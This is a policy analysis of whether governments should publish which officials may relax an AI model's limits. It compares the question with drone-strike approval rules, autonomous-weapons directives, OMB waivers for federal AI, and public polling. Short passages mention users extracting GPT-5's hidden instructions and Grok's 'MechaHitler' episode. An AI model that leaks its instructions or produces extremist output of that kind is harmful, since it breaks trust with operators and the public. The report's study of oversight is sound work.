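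### Hidden instructions in other models

Other developers have also changed models or given them instructions without telling users. In August 2025 Willison found that OpenAI's GPT-5 could give the date even when a developer's instructions did not include it, and he concluded that OpenAI was adding hidden text. Another user, Tommy Hughes, extracted what appeared to be that text, including a setting that kept answers fairly short. Willison could not confirm it but thought it was probably accurate. The setting was harmless, but a contractor building a government system on the same model could have written all the visible instructions without knowing everything the model received.

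Willison wrote in April 2026 that Anthropic was the only major laboratory to publish the standing instructions for its chat products, in an archive going back to July 2024. He turned the archive into a searchable history and compared the instructions for two successive Claude models line by line. Outsiders can track changes this way when a company keeps its published settings up to date.

Even this archive covers only part of what users receive. Anthropic's *System prompts* states that, for current models, the company publishes one version of the core instructions, used in some chats with web search turned off. The published updates do not apply to customers who use Claude through its API. Anthropic has also released new features in its consumer apps with only short announcements on Twitter, and Willison had to work out what they did.

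Outsiders can also suspect secrecy where there may be none. In July 2025 an anonymous customer reported that Grok 4 Heavy, xAI's most expensive version, available to anyone for $300 a month, refused to reveal its instructions. Willison first took this as a retreat from xAI's promise of openness. He later added that a display bug might explain it, and that nobody outside xAI could tell for sure. Probing a model is evidently a poor substitute for a reliable record, even when the public has access to the model.

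### What a published chain cannot settle

One argument for caring more about settings is that a model's behavior directly affects people. If a model mistakes an innocent man for a suspect, the mistake harms him, and it hardly helps him that a deputy director had the power to change the model's settings. Institutions also respond to behavior. 404 Media's *Grok Exposes Underlying Prompts for Its AI Personas* reports that a planned partnership between xAI and the US government fell apart after the "MechaHitler" episode. The Defense Department still signed its own agreement with xAI that month, so the behavior did not deter every agency.

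A sound chain of approval can also approve bad settings. In the invented case, the division head, the general counsel, the deputy director and the developer might all agree to the ranking, and the model could still confuse two men with the same name. Nearly every judge in the case approved James II's dispensation for Hales, partly because James had chosen the judges. Supporters of publication might answer that the public should then know who appoints the general counsel. But by the same reasoning the public should also know who appoints that person, and so on up to the president and Congress, whose powers are already public.

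An office with the power to relax a model's behavior may hardly ever use it. If the deputy director approved no changes for five years, the original settings would affect people every day while her power went unused. The philosopher Philip Pettit has argued that unused power still matters, because a person with a kind master is not free if the master could interfere whenever he liked. This reasoning applies well to an official who can secretly remove a limit on surveillance in an afternoon, but less well to one who needs a new model from the developer and must tell two committees first.

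On balance, the power to change settings matters more than the settings only for standing instructions and filters that staff can alter quickly and without the public seeing. For lasting limits, such as a contractual ban on domestic surveillance, the text matters more. Public criticism led to tighter wording in OpenAI's version of that ban within days. If an agency published its approval chain and used that as a reason to withhold the wording of such a ban, the public would be worse informed.

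The proposal can still be justified despite this conclusion. A government will keep many settings on classified networks secret, so for those systems the public will see either the approval chain or nothing. Publishing the chain therefore has to be useful, even if publishing the settings would be more so.

### What pollsters asked

Five polls taken between February 25 and March 12, 2026, asked Americans who should set limits on military AI. ITIF, a technology policy think tank, commissioned the earliest, *Most Americans Say Tech Companies Should Be Allowed to Set AI Limits* (2026). The *National Tracking Poll* (2026) came from Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI). Data for Progress (2026), The Economist/YouGov (2026) and Change Research's *Voter Views on AI Companies and Military Use* (2026) asked their own versions of the question.

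| Poll | Dates and sample | What it asked | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| ITIF | February 25; 1,976 adults | Should AI companies be allowed to restrict uses such as domestic surveillance or autonomous weapons, or have to give the military full access? | Allowed to restrict 53%, full access 29% |
| Data for Progress | March 6–8; 1,251 likely voters | Should the government "be able to compel AI companies to provide unrestricted access" for military operations? | Agree 39%, disagree 53% |
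| ARI | March 6–8; 2,200 adults | What should the government do if a company refuses to allow domestic mass surveillance or fully autonomous lethal weapons? | Negotiate limits 41%, ban the company from US business 16%, require it to allow the uses 12%, not sure 31% |
| The Economist/YouGov | March 6–9; 1,563 adult citizens | Should companies be able to restrict military use, or should the military use AI tools "any way it wants"? | Companies 44%, military 25%, not sure 32% |
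| Change Research | March 8–12; 1,541 registered voters | Who should decide when a company objects to some military uses? | Company 42%, compromise 23%, military 17% |

No poll found a majority in favor of giving the military whatever access it wanted. But these opinions are not firmly held, since more than half of ITIF's respondents had heard little or nothing about the dispute with Anthropic. Opinion also split sharply by party. In the Economist/YouGov poll, Democrats favored company limits by 64% to 10%, while Republicans favored the military by 47% to 24% (YouGov, 2026). Some of those views might reverse under a Democratic defense secretary.

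People can support company limits without trusting companies. When ITIF asked whom people trusted most on AI decisions, an independent scientific or ethics board came first with 22%, while the military and AI companies each got 14%. In September, 74% of adults told the Quinnipiac University Poll that they had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies.

Data for Progress came closest to separating a power from its use. It asked twice about the government's power to compel companies, the second time for analyzing citizens' personal data. Agreement fell from 39% to 29% overall and from 55% to 40% among Republicans, who went from a majority in favor to a majority against. The two questions also had different introductions, which may account for some of the drop. Still, many people's view of who should have the power seems to depend on what they expect the government to do with it.

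People also agree more about some settings than about who should control them. In a March Fox News poll of 1,001 registered voters, 93% wanted a human to make the final decision on a strike that could kill people. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 1,397 adults the same month, found more division over using AI to select military targets, with 51% against and 36% in favor.

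The answers Change Research reported did not include Congress, though some people who chose "something else" volunteered it. A Fox News poll in December 2025 had offered Congress as an answer, but to a question about AI development in general. Men and voters aged 65 and over leaned toward Congress, while women and younger voters preferred that the industry monitor itself.

None of the five polls asked whether the public or legislators should be told which officials can relax a model's limits. A pollster could ask people whether they would rather know who may lift the limits on a military model or which limits are currently lifted. Judging by poll respondents' answers on lethal force, many would probably choose to know which limits are lifted.

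## What published approval chains elsewhere have cost and achieved

People who disagree about the draft notice also disagree about the benefits and drawbacks of publishing an approval chain. No agency is known to have published one for relaxed AI behavior, so the evidence has to come from other kinds of decisions. Governments have released their approval chains for killing terrorism suspects, fielding autonomous weapons and exempting AI systems from safety checks, in some cases only after someone sued. The rules on killing are the hardest test of whether publication is safe, because the suspects have a strong motive to study them.

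### The rules for drone strikes

In May 2013 the Obama administration wrote down its procedure for capturing or killing terrorism suspects outside war zones. *Procedures for Approving Direct Action Against Terrorist Targets* (2013) required two rounds of approval. An agency first wrote a plan for its operations. Its general counsel and a White House lawyer reviewed the plan, cabinet-level officials discussed it, and the president decided.

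The agency then had to nominate each person it wanted to kill. It compiled a profile that listed gaps and contradictions in the intelligence, and its lawyers confirmed that the strike would be lawful. The agency head could approve the nomination only if all the relevant cabinet-level officials agreed and the president knew of the decision in advance. The agency head could not delegate this power. If the suspect was American, or if the officials disagreed, the president decided.

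Departures from an approved plan also went to the president after a legal review, even when a target might soon escape. Within 48 hours of a strike, the agency had to report how many combatants it had killed or wounded and what other damage it had done.

The administration published a fact sheet about these rules the day after it adopted them, but kept the text classified. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) sued for its release. Courthouse News reported that a judge questioned in February 2016 whether the government could withhold the whole document, and that the government stopped trying to do so the next month. In August it released 18 pages with parts blacked out. Just Security's *The Presidential Policy Guidance for targeting and capture* called the redactions fairly modest. They covered most of what a suspect's profile had to contain, at least one condition for a strike, and the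 identity of some participants in the review. Readers could still follow nearly all of the approval chain.

Later administrations changed the rules three times.

| Rules | Who approved strikes | Who approved departures from the rules | Report after a strike | How the public learned of them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | The president approved plans; an agency head could approve a named target if the cabinet-level officials agreed | The president | 48 hours | Fact sheet in 2013; redacted text in 2016 after a lawsuit |
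| 2017 | The president, for groups not yet approved as targets and in other cases that remain secret; otherwise as each plan provided | Officials reviewed them as part of the plan | 14 days after an operation or campaign ended | Press reports in 2017; redacted text in 2021 after a lawsuit |
| 2022 | The president approved plans for each country and named targets | The president, in advance or case by case | 48 hours, then a fuller report within seven days | Public notice in 2022; redacted text in 2023 after lawsuits |
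| 2025 | Senior commanders, for targets with an official terrorist designation | Unknown | Unknown | Press reports, which Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth confirmed |

In the 2017 version, *Principles, Standards, and Procedures for Direct Action Against Terrorist Targets*, the White House asked each agency to propose how far down the hierarchy the power to approve strikes should go. The ACLU describes the result as delegating presidential authority to regional military commanders. The 2022 version, the White House's *Presidential Policy Memorandum Governing Direct Action Counterterrorism Operations*, returned most of that authority to the president.

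In February 2025 Hegseth signed a directive that loosened the rules again. CBS News' *Trump eases rules on military raids and airstrikes* reports that he confirmed it by reposting a news story with the word "Correct". Air & Space Forces Magazine noted that it was unclear when the change had taken effect or how many operations had relied on it. The public learned that commanders had gained power, but not the procedure for using it.

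The lawsuits let outsiders read the rules in use for roughly a quarter of the time between May 2013 and February 2025, and only with parts missing. The 2013 text was public for about 14 months before the next rules replaced it. The White House had already suspended the 2017 rules when their text came out, as Gulf News' *Trump’s secret rules for drone strikes outside war zones disclosed* reported. The 2022 text was public for about 20 months before Hegseth's directive.

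The rules also changed about once every four years, although once every ten years had seemed plausible for a settled institution. At that rate, a published chain has about a 78% chance of still being accurate a year later. Every change except the one in 2022 came within a year of a new president taking office, so it would make sense for a government that publishes its approval chain to reissue it soon after an election.

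Publication did make the changes easier to judge. Anyone can now see that the 2013 rules gave agencies 48 hours to report on a strike, the 2017 rules gave them at least 14 days, and the 2022 rules returned to 48 hours. But publication cannot be credited with the stricter 2022 rules, because President Biden's officials had suspended the 2017 rules and begun their own review before the public could read the 2017 rules.

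### The harm officials predicted

Besides resisting the release of the text, the U.S. government refused from 2018 to 2020 to confirm or deny that it had replaced the 2013 rules, even though the New York Times had reported the change. In its *Reply Memorandum of Law* (2020), the government argued that confirming or denying this could seriously harm national security.

They relied on a declaration by Ellen Knight, a senior records official at the National Security Council. Knight wrote that terrorists who knew more about current standards and procedures could more easily change their behavior to avoid detection or attack. She also argued that foreign governments might feel compelled to respond to an official White House statement, which would carry more weight than a disclosure in a Defense Department report.

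In *Memorandum Opinion* (2020), Judge Ramos found the public part of her declaration too vague to justify the secrecy, because it did not explain how a target would use the information. But after reading its four classified paragraphs, he accepted that the danger was "logical and plausible". That is a low standard, which courts apply with deference to the executive on national security, so his finding does not mean he thought harm was likely. He rejected a separate claim that confirming the change would expose intelligence sources and methods, because he saw no connection between the two.

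The government lost anyway because of its own mistake. In 2019 the Defense Department had given journalists a report on an ambush in Niger, and one paragraph of it mentioned the new rules. Ramos held that after this, it no longer made sense to refuse to confirm that the rules existed.

Two years later, a different administration volunteered the same kind of fact when it told Congress, in an unclassified notice in November 2022, that the president had approved new standards and procedures for strikes (White House, 2022). If confirming a change of rules was as dangerous as the government had argued, this notice should have been dangerous too, especially since the new rules were stricter, which is arguably the kind of change potential targets would most want to know about.

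This is good evidence that officials exaggerated the danger in 2020, but the two cases differ. Knight's classified paragraphs may have described something specific to that period, such as an operation in a country whose government did not want to discuss it. Officials also chose the timing and wording of the 2022 notice.

Her public argument treated "standards and procedures" together, but the difference between them matters for AI. A fighter who knows the standard for strikes, that American forces must be nearly certain no civilians will die, might stay close to civilians. He gains much less from knowing a procedure, such as a general counsel's review of the plan. A model's settings are comparable to the standard, and the draft notice would publish only procedures.

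Officials still considered parts of the chain sensitive. The released version of the 2022 rules blacks out whom an agency had to consult before proposing a plan for a country. An intelligence agency might similarly want to omit an office whose existence it does not acknowledge. It could publish the rest of the chain and state that an unnamed office must also agree.

### Whether officials followed the strike rules

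The Niger ambush offers the most detailed public evidence on compliance. In October 2017, an American special operations team and its Nigerien partners went looking for an Islamic State leader but did not find him. As they returned, militants attacked them near the village of Tongo Tongo, killing four American and four Nigerien soldiers.

The 2013 rules required high-level approval for American raids against terrorists but not for advising and accompanying another country's forces. The team was in Niger to advise, but according to the investigation that Ramos describes, which included 143 interviews, Americans below the level of senior commander decided to pursue the leader, not the Nigeriens. The investigators thought the mission looked more like an American operation than a Nigerien one. They found that US forces had a "casual understanding" of the rules for working with their partners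 and applied them casually.

The head of US Africa Command took a more favorable view, telling the defense secretary that American forces in Niger had followed presidential guidance. But even by his account, a small team could turn an advisory mission into a different kind of mission without a senior official's approval. The text of the 2013 rules had been public for 14 months, but publishing it evidently did not ensure that the soldiers understood it.

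The 2013 fact sheet told the public that the United States would use lethal force only against people who posed a continuing, imminent threat to Americans. In April 2015 the Wall Street Journal reported that Obama had secretly waived the imminent-threat requirement for CIA strikes in Pakistan. The report came days after the White House admitted that a January strike there had accidentally killed two hostages, Warren Weinstein and Giovanni Lo Porto.

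Nobody had broken the procedure, since the president could approve exceptions and the fact sheet had reserved his authority to do so. But the fact sheet would have misled readers about the rules in the country where the CIA had carried out most of its drone strikes. An agency could likewise publish, truthfully, that its deputy director approves relaxations of AI behavior one by one, while a standing exception covers its busiest unit. The draft notice's yearly count would not reveal this if the agency counted the standing exception as a single approval. The agency should also have to report how many units or systems each approval covers.

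Presidents could also avoid the rules by changing where they applied. The rules did not cover "areas of active hostilities", which in 2016 meant Afghanistan, Iraq and Syria. In early 2017 President Trump added parts of Yemen and Somalia, so commanders there no longer needed the usual approvals. The ACLU sued for records about a deadly January 2017 raid in Yemen, partly to learn what exceptions the administration was making to its rules on protecting civilians.

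All three published versions left the president free to act outside them. The 2017 text reserved his power "to authorize action inconsistent with this guidance". The 2013 and 2017 versions also stated that they gave nobody a right to sue, so the family of someone killed in breach of the rules could cite the published text but not ask a court to enforce it.

### Chains for autonomous weapons and defence AI

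Since 2012, the Defense Department has published which officials approve autonomous weapons, without anyone having to sue. Under the January 2023 version of Directive 3000.09, weapons that need special review go to three senior officials before development and to three before use in the field. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews, joined by the under secretary for research and engineering for the first and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment for the second. The deputy defense secretary can waive the reviews for urgent military need.

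The department keeps secret which weapons have gone through this process, so outsiders cannot judge how well officials follow it. There is no publicly documented harm from publishing the approvers' titles. Of the military examples, the directive is the closest match to the draft notice because it identifies the offices and the waiver authority while leaving individual decisions classified. It also weakens any claim that naming the approvers of a military technology is inherently too dangerous. Trump's June 2026 order to update the directive could change who the approvers are.

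Britain's Ministry of Defence published its AI rules, JSP 936, in November 2024. Each major part of the ministry must appoint a Responsible AI Senior Officer to oversee how it manages AI's ethical and safety risks, and riskier projects need approval from more senior people. The ministry generally doesn't publish its assessments of particular military systems. The rules are too recent, and the decisions under them too private, to provide much evidence on compliance or harm.

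Canada most explicitly bases who must approve a system on how much is at stake. Its Directive on Automated Decision-Making, in force since 2019, covers software that makes or supports administrative decisions, such as those on benefits or visas. Departments complete a questionnaire that rates each system's impact from level one to level four. Systems at levels one and two need no special approval. Level three requires approval from the deputy head, the department's top civil servant, and level four requires approval from the Treasury Board, a committee of ministers. Departments must also publish the completed assessments.

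It would be sensible to require different levels of approval for different relaxations. An agency's chief AI officer could approve a change that lets a model discuss battlefield injuries, while a change that lets it rank people for surveillance would need the deputy director's approval. The agency could publish the levels and the approver for each.

Canada's experience also shows that departments do not always follow a published rule. In 2024 Joanna Redden, a researcher at Western University, released a register of about 300 automated tools, nearly all in the federal government. Departments had published fewer than 20 assessments. Many of the tools probably did not need one, because they did not help make decisions about individuals. But The Globe and Mail reported in 2021 that the defence department had used AI services to assess job candidates without completing an assessment. The directive,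 as issued, excluded national security systems, so it offers little evidence about what an adversary might learn.

In October 2024, the Biden administration issued a framework for AI in national security systems that let an agency's chief AI officer waive required safeguards for a particular use after explaining the reasons in writing. It is unclear whether those waiver rules still stand, because Trump revoked the executive order that had called for them in January 2025 and his administration has since issued its own instructions on military AI. Until the government clarifies their status, the rules are not a reliable check on relaxations at intelligence agencies or on classified military networks.

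### Waivers at civilian agencies

The rules for civilian agencies have a clearer status. In April 2025 the White House budget office, OMB, issued memorandum M-25-21, which requires safeguards for *high-impact* AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. Among other things, agencies must test these systems before use, assess their effects, monitor them, train their operators and let people appeal.

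An agency's chief AI officer may waive any of these safeguards for a particular system. The officer must find in writing that applying the safeguard would make people less safe or their rights less secure overall, or would create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". No one below the officer may make this decision. The officer must tell OMB within 30 days, certify each year that the waiver is still valid, and publish a summary with the reasons.

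Even when an agency's use of AI is secret, OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) requires the agency to publish how many uses have at least one waived safeguard and how many safeguards it has waived for each. This is a precedent for the yearly counts in the draft notice. OMB also prohibits agencies from withholding entries from their public lists of AI uses to avoid embarrassment or conceal a violation of law.

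Unlike relaxations, which change what a model will refuse, these waivers excuse an agency from testing or supervising a system. The rules exempt intelligence agencies and national security systems, so they would not cover the unit that wants to rank 40 foreigners by threat. They do seem to cover waivers for the Defense Department's ordinary administrative AI, because OMB's instructions exempt the department from listing its AI uses but not from reporting waivers.

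The best available count of published waivers is from spring 2026. For FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*, reporters contacted 28 agencies after the April 3 deadline for applying the safeguards and identified one waiver in use. The Energy Department had excused a document-search tool at Los Alamos National Laboratory from independent review, although it had also classified the tool as not high-impact, which would make the waiver unnecessary. Agencies may have published more waivers by late 2026.

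A count that low could mean that agencies are applying the safeguards, and some were. The Labor Department told FedScoop that it had paused or discontinued every use that did not meet the safeguards. The Department of Veterans Affairs reported on the safeguards for 90 high-impact uses and ended four others.

But agencies could avoid the safeguards more easily by deciding that a system was not high-impact after all. The Energy Department reclassified two uses this way, and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) reclassified one. The cases FedScoop described included these three reclassifications and only one waiver. In August the government's personnel agency advised that some AI tools for evaluating job applicants probably are not high-impact either, according to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026).

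Each of these decisions may have been correct. A tool that tidies up an applicant's file, for example, may have little effect on who gets the job. M-25-21 also requires agencies to publish a decision that a use is not high-impact if the use belongs to a category that OMB presumes is high-impact. But OMB's later reporting instructions describe only how to publish waivers. An agency choosing between a public waiver and a less public reclassification would have a clear reason to prefer reclassification.

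In Niger, a raid could avoid the usual approvals if it counted as advice to a partner. An agency using AI could similarly avoid approvals for relaxing the AI's behavior by calling the change a software update or a correction of excessive refusals. The draft notice's broad scope leaves less room for such relabeling, but the notice would be even stronger if someone outside the requesting unit decided which changes count as relaxations.

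Several agencies did not publish required updates to their lists of AI uses. FedScoop found none from the departments of Justice, Homeland Security, Transportation, Commerce, and Health and Human Services. Homeland Security had been partly shut down for more than 50 days, but an expert at the Brookings Institution, a think tank, told FedScoop that this did not excuse the missing update. Agencies without waivers are supposed to say so publicly, but most lists did not mention waivers, so readers could not tell whether an agency had granted none or had failed to report them.

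The civilian approval chain has lasted better than the rules on strikes. Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy* notes that the Trump administration kept the waiver process from the Biden administration's memo. The process probably survived partly because it gives agencies flexibility, which both administrations wanted.

### Pressure, delay and signals to adversaries

One fear about the draft notice is that it would put pressure on the officials it identifies. A foreign service might try to recruit or blackmail them, activists might harass them, and the officials might protect themselves by rejecting reasonable requests. There is no documented case of this under any of the published chains.

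The clearest example of pressure on officials who review military decisions came from inside the government. In February 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth removed the top military lawyers of the Army, Navy and Air Force, telling reporters he wanted no "roadblocks to orders given by a commander-in-chief". Their positions had to be public, but publication did not cause their removal. A secret chain would have left them just as exposed to him, and would have made it harder for the public to understand what their removal might change.

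Naming an office instead of a person reduces the risk from outsiders more for some offices than for others. It does nothing for a defense secretary and little for an agency's only chief AI officer, whose name anyone can look up. It helps more with a mid-level post that several people fill in turn, like the senior duty officer who approves emergency relaxations under the draft notice. Small changes can also help, such as replacing the contact person's email address in public lists with a general one for inquiries, which OMB lets agencies do.

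Delay is the best-documented drawback of approval chains. In 2015 The Intercept published a leaked military study of strikes in Yemen and Somalia in 2011 and 2012. The study found that President Obama took an average of 58 days to approve a target. CBS News reports that seven decision-makers had to agree and that one objection could stop a strike. In 2025 a defense official complained that White House involvement had slowed responses to time-sensitive targets, according to Air Force Times' *Trump administration eases restrictions on military airstrikes*. A White House spokesman dismissed the old approvals as "Biden-era bureaucracy" in the Washington Examiner's *Trump eases requirements on military raids and airstrikes*.

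All of this delay came from the number of approvals. The chain in the leaked study was slow even though it was secret when officials were using it. Some of the delay was also useful. A senior defense official told CBS News that the faster process of 2025 raised the risk of flawed decisions and civilian deaths.

Publication could delay changes to the approval chain. Hegseth's 2025 directive could take effect as soon as he signed it, but under the draft notice he would have had to announce it 30 days earlier. A government that expects to reorganize in a crisis could reasonably ask for an exception that lets it publish such a change without the wait.

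The remaining worry is that adversaries learn something useful from published chains. Nobody has publicly documented an operation that failed because someone read one, but this does not prove that none did. If a suspect changed his routine after reading the 2013 rules and escaped, American officials might never learn why, and if they did, they would probably classify the explanation.

The silence is reassuring only to the extent that the public would have heard of any harm. Suppose an analyst starts with a 30% estimate that releasing the 2013 rules caused serious harm. If the public would hear of such harm one time in five, hearing nothing should lower her estimate only to about 26%. If it would hear four times in five, her estimate should fall to about 8%. For strikes against terrorists, one time in five seems more realistic.

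The government had a strong reason to produce examples in the later lawsuits. By 2020 the text of the 2013 rules had been public for four years, and evidence that its publication had helped a terrorist would have greatly strengthened Knight's declaration. In the public part of the declaration, as Ramos summarizes it, Knight predicts harm from a new disclosure but doesn't mention any from the old one. Knight may have mentioned some in the four classified paragraphs.

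The case for publication therefore relies more on how little the draft notice reveals about what a model will do than on this silence. The autonomous weapons directive has disclosed similar information for 14 years.

### What makes a published chain bind

A published approval chain changes behavior only if someone can discover a breach and act on it. That usually starts with records. Under the 2013 and 2022 strike rules, agencies had to describe each operation in writing within two days, so a reviewer could compare the result with the approval.

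Records of AI use may be less complete. In August 2026 the National Archives told agencies that they need not keep records of AI used for "personal convenience" (Will 2026, *Agencies can use some AI without creating records, memo says*). Graham (2026), in *National Archives says agencies' AI use does not automatically create federal records*, describes the guidance as rejecting a single approach for every case. An agency would probably have to keep the deputy director's written approval, because it records an official decision, but it might not keep an analyst's conversations with the relaxed model. If it didn't, an inspector could confirm that the deputy director had allowed the ranking of 40 people but not that the analysts had stopped at 40. A rule on relaxations should require agencies to log both the change and its use.

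Someone also has to read the logs, and inspectors general are the obvious candidates because they work inside agencies but can report to Congress. But another published procedure failed to protect them from dismissal. Federal law requires the president to give Congress 30 days' notice and detailed reasons before removing an inspector general. In January 2025 Trump dismissed about 17, including the Defense Department's, without doing so. A federal judge ruled that September that the dismissals were unlawful but declined to reinstate the inspectors, partly because the president could give the notice and remove them again a month later.

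Because the rule was public, everyone could see at once that the president had broken it. But the breach had no lasting consequence for him, and the inspectors still lost their jobs. The draft notice's 30-day waiting period for changes could fail in the same way. A president who wanted to give one loyal official control over relaxations could ignore the wait and accept a few days of bad publicity. Congress could make this harder by refusing to fund any relaxation approved outside the published chain.

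Outsiders can audit agencies more easily when a rule sets specific duties than when it merely asks agencies to use AI responsibly. FedScoop's reporters could check agencies against M-25-21 because OMB had published a deadline and a list of safeguards. They found that EPA was still using a high-impact system that did not yet meet all the requirements, although the memo requires agencies to stop using such systems. NASA told them that its one high-impact use had proper safeguards, but its published list showed that nobody had finished the independent review.

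Reporters cannot inspect classified networks, so an inspector general or a cleared auditor would have to compare the settings in force with the approvals on file. If a filter is off and no approval exists, someone has bypassed the chain. This check would have worked poorly for the strike rules, which required officials to judge whether a threat was imminent. It should work better for AI, because a computer can record when someone changed a filter or a line of instructions, and from which account.

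Emergency exceptions that last too long are another way around an approval chain. The 2022 strike rules handled urgency by speeding up the decision without moving it to a lower level. An agency head who needed to act immediately could get a quick decision from the president through one of three senior White House advisers. The president's approval of a named target normally lasted only until the next annual review.

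An expiry date does little to limit an exception if the official who granted it can also renew it. Under the National Emergencies Act of 1976, a national emergency ends after a year unless the president extends it. Jimmy Carter declared one over Iran in November 1979, and presidents have extended it every year since. M-25-21 has the same weakness, because the chief AI officer who grants a waiver also certifies each year that it remains valid.

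The draft notice avoids this problem in emergencies, when the senior duty officer can relax a model for 72 hours but needs the deputy director's approval to continue. The problem remains for ordinary relaxations, because the deputy director both approves them and renews them every 180 days. Requiring the inspector general to review the logs before each renewal would fix this without slowing the original decision.
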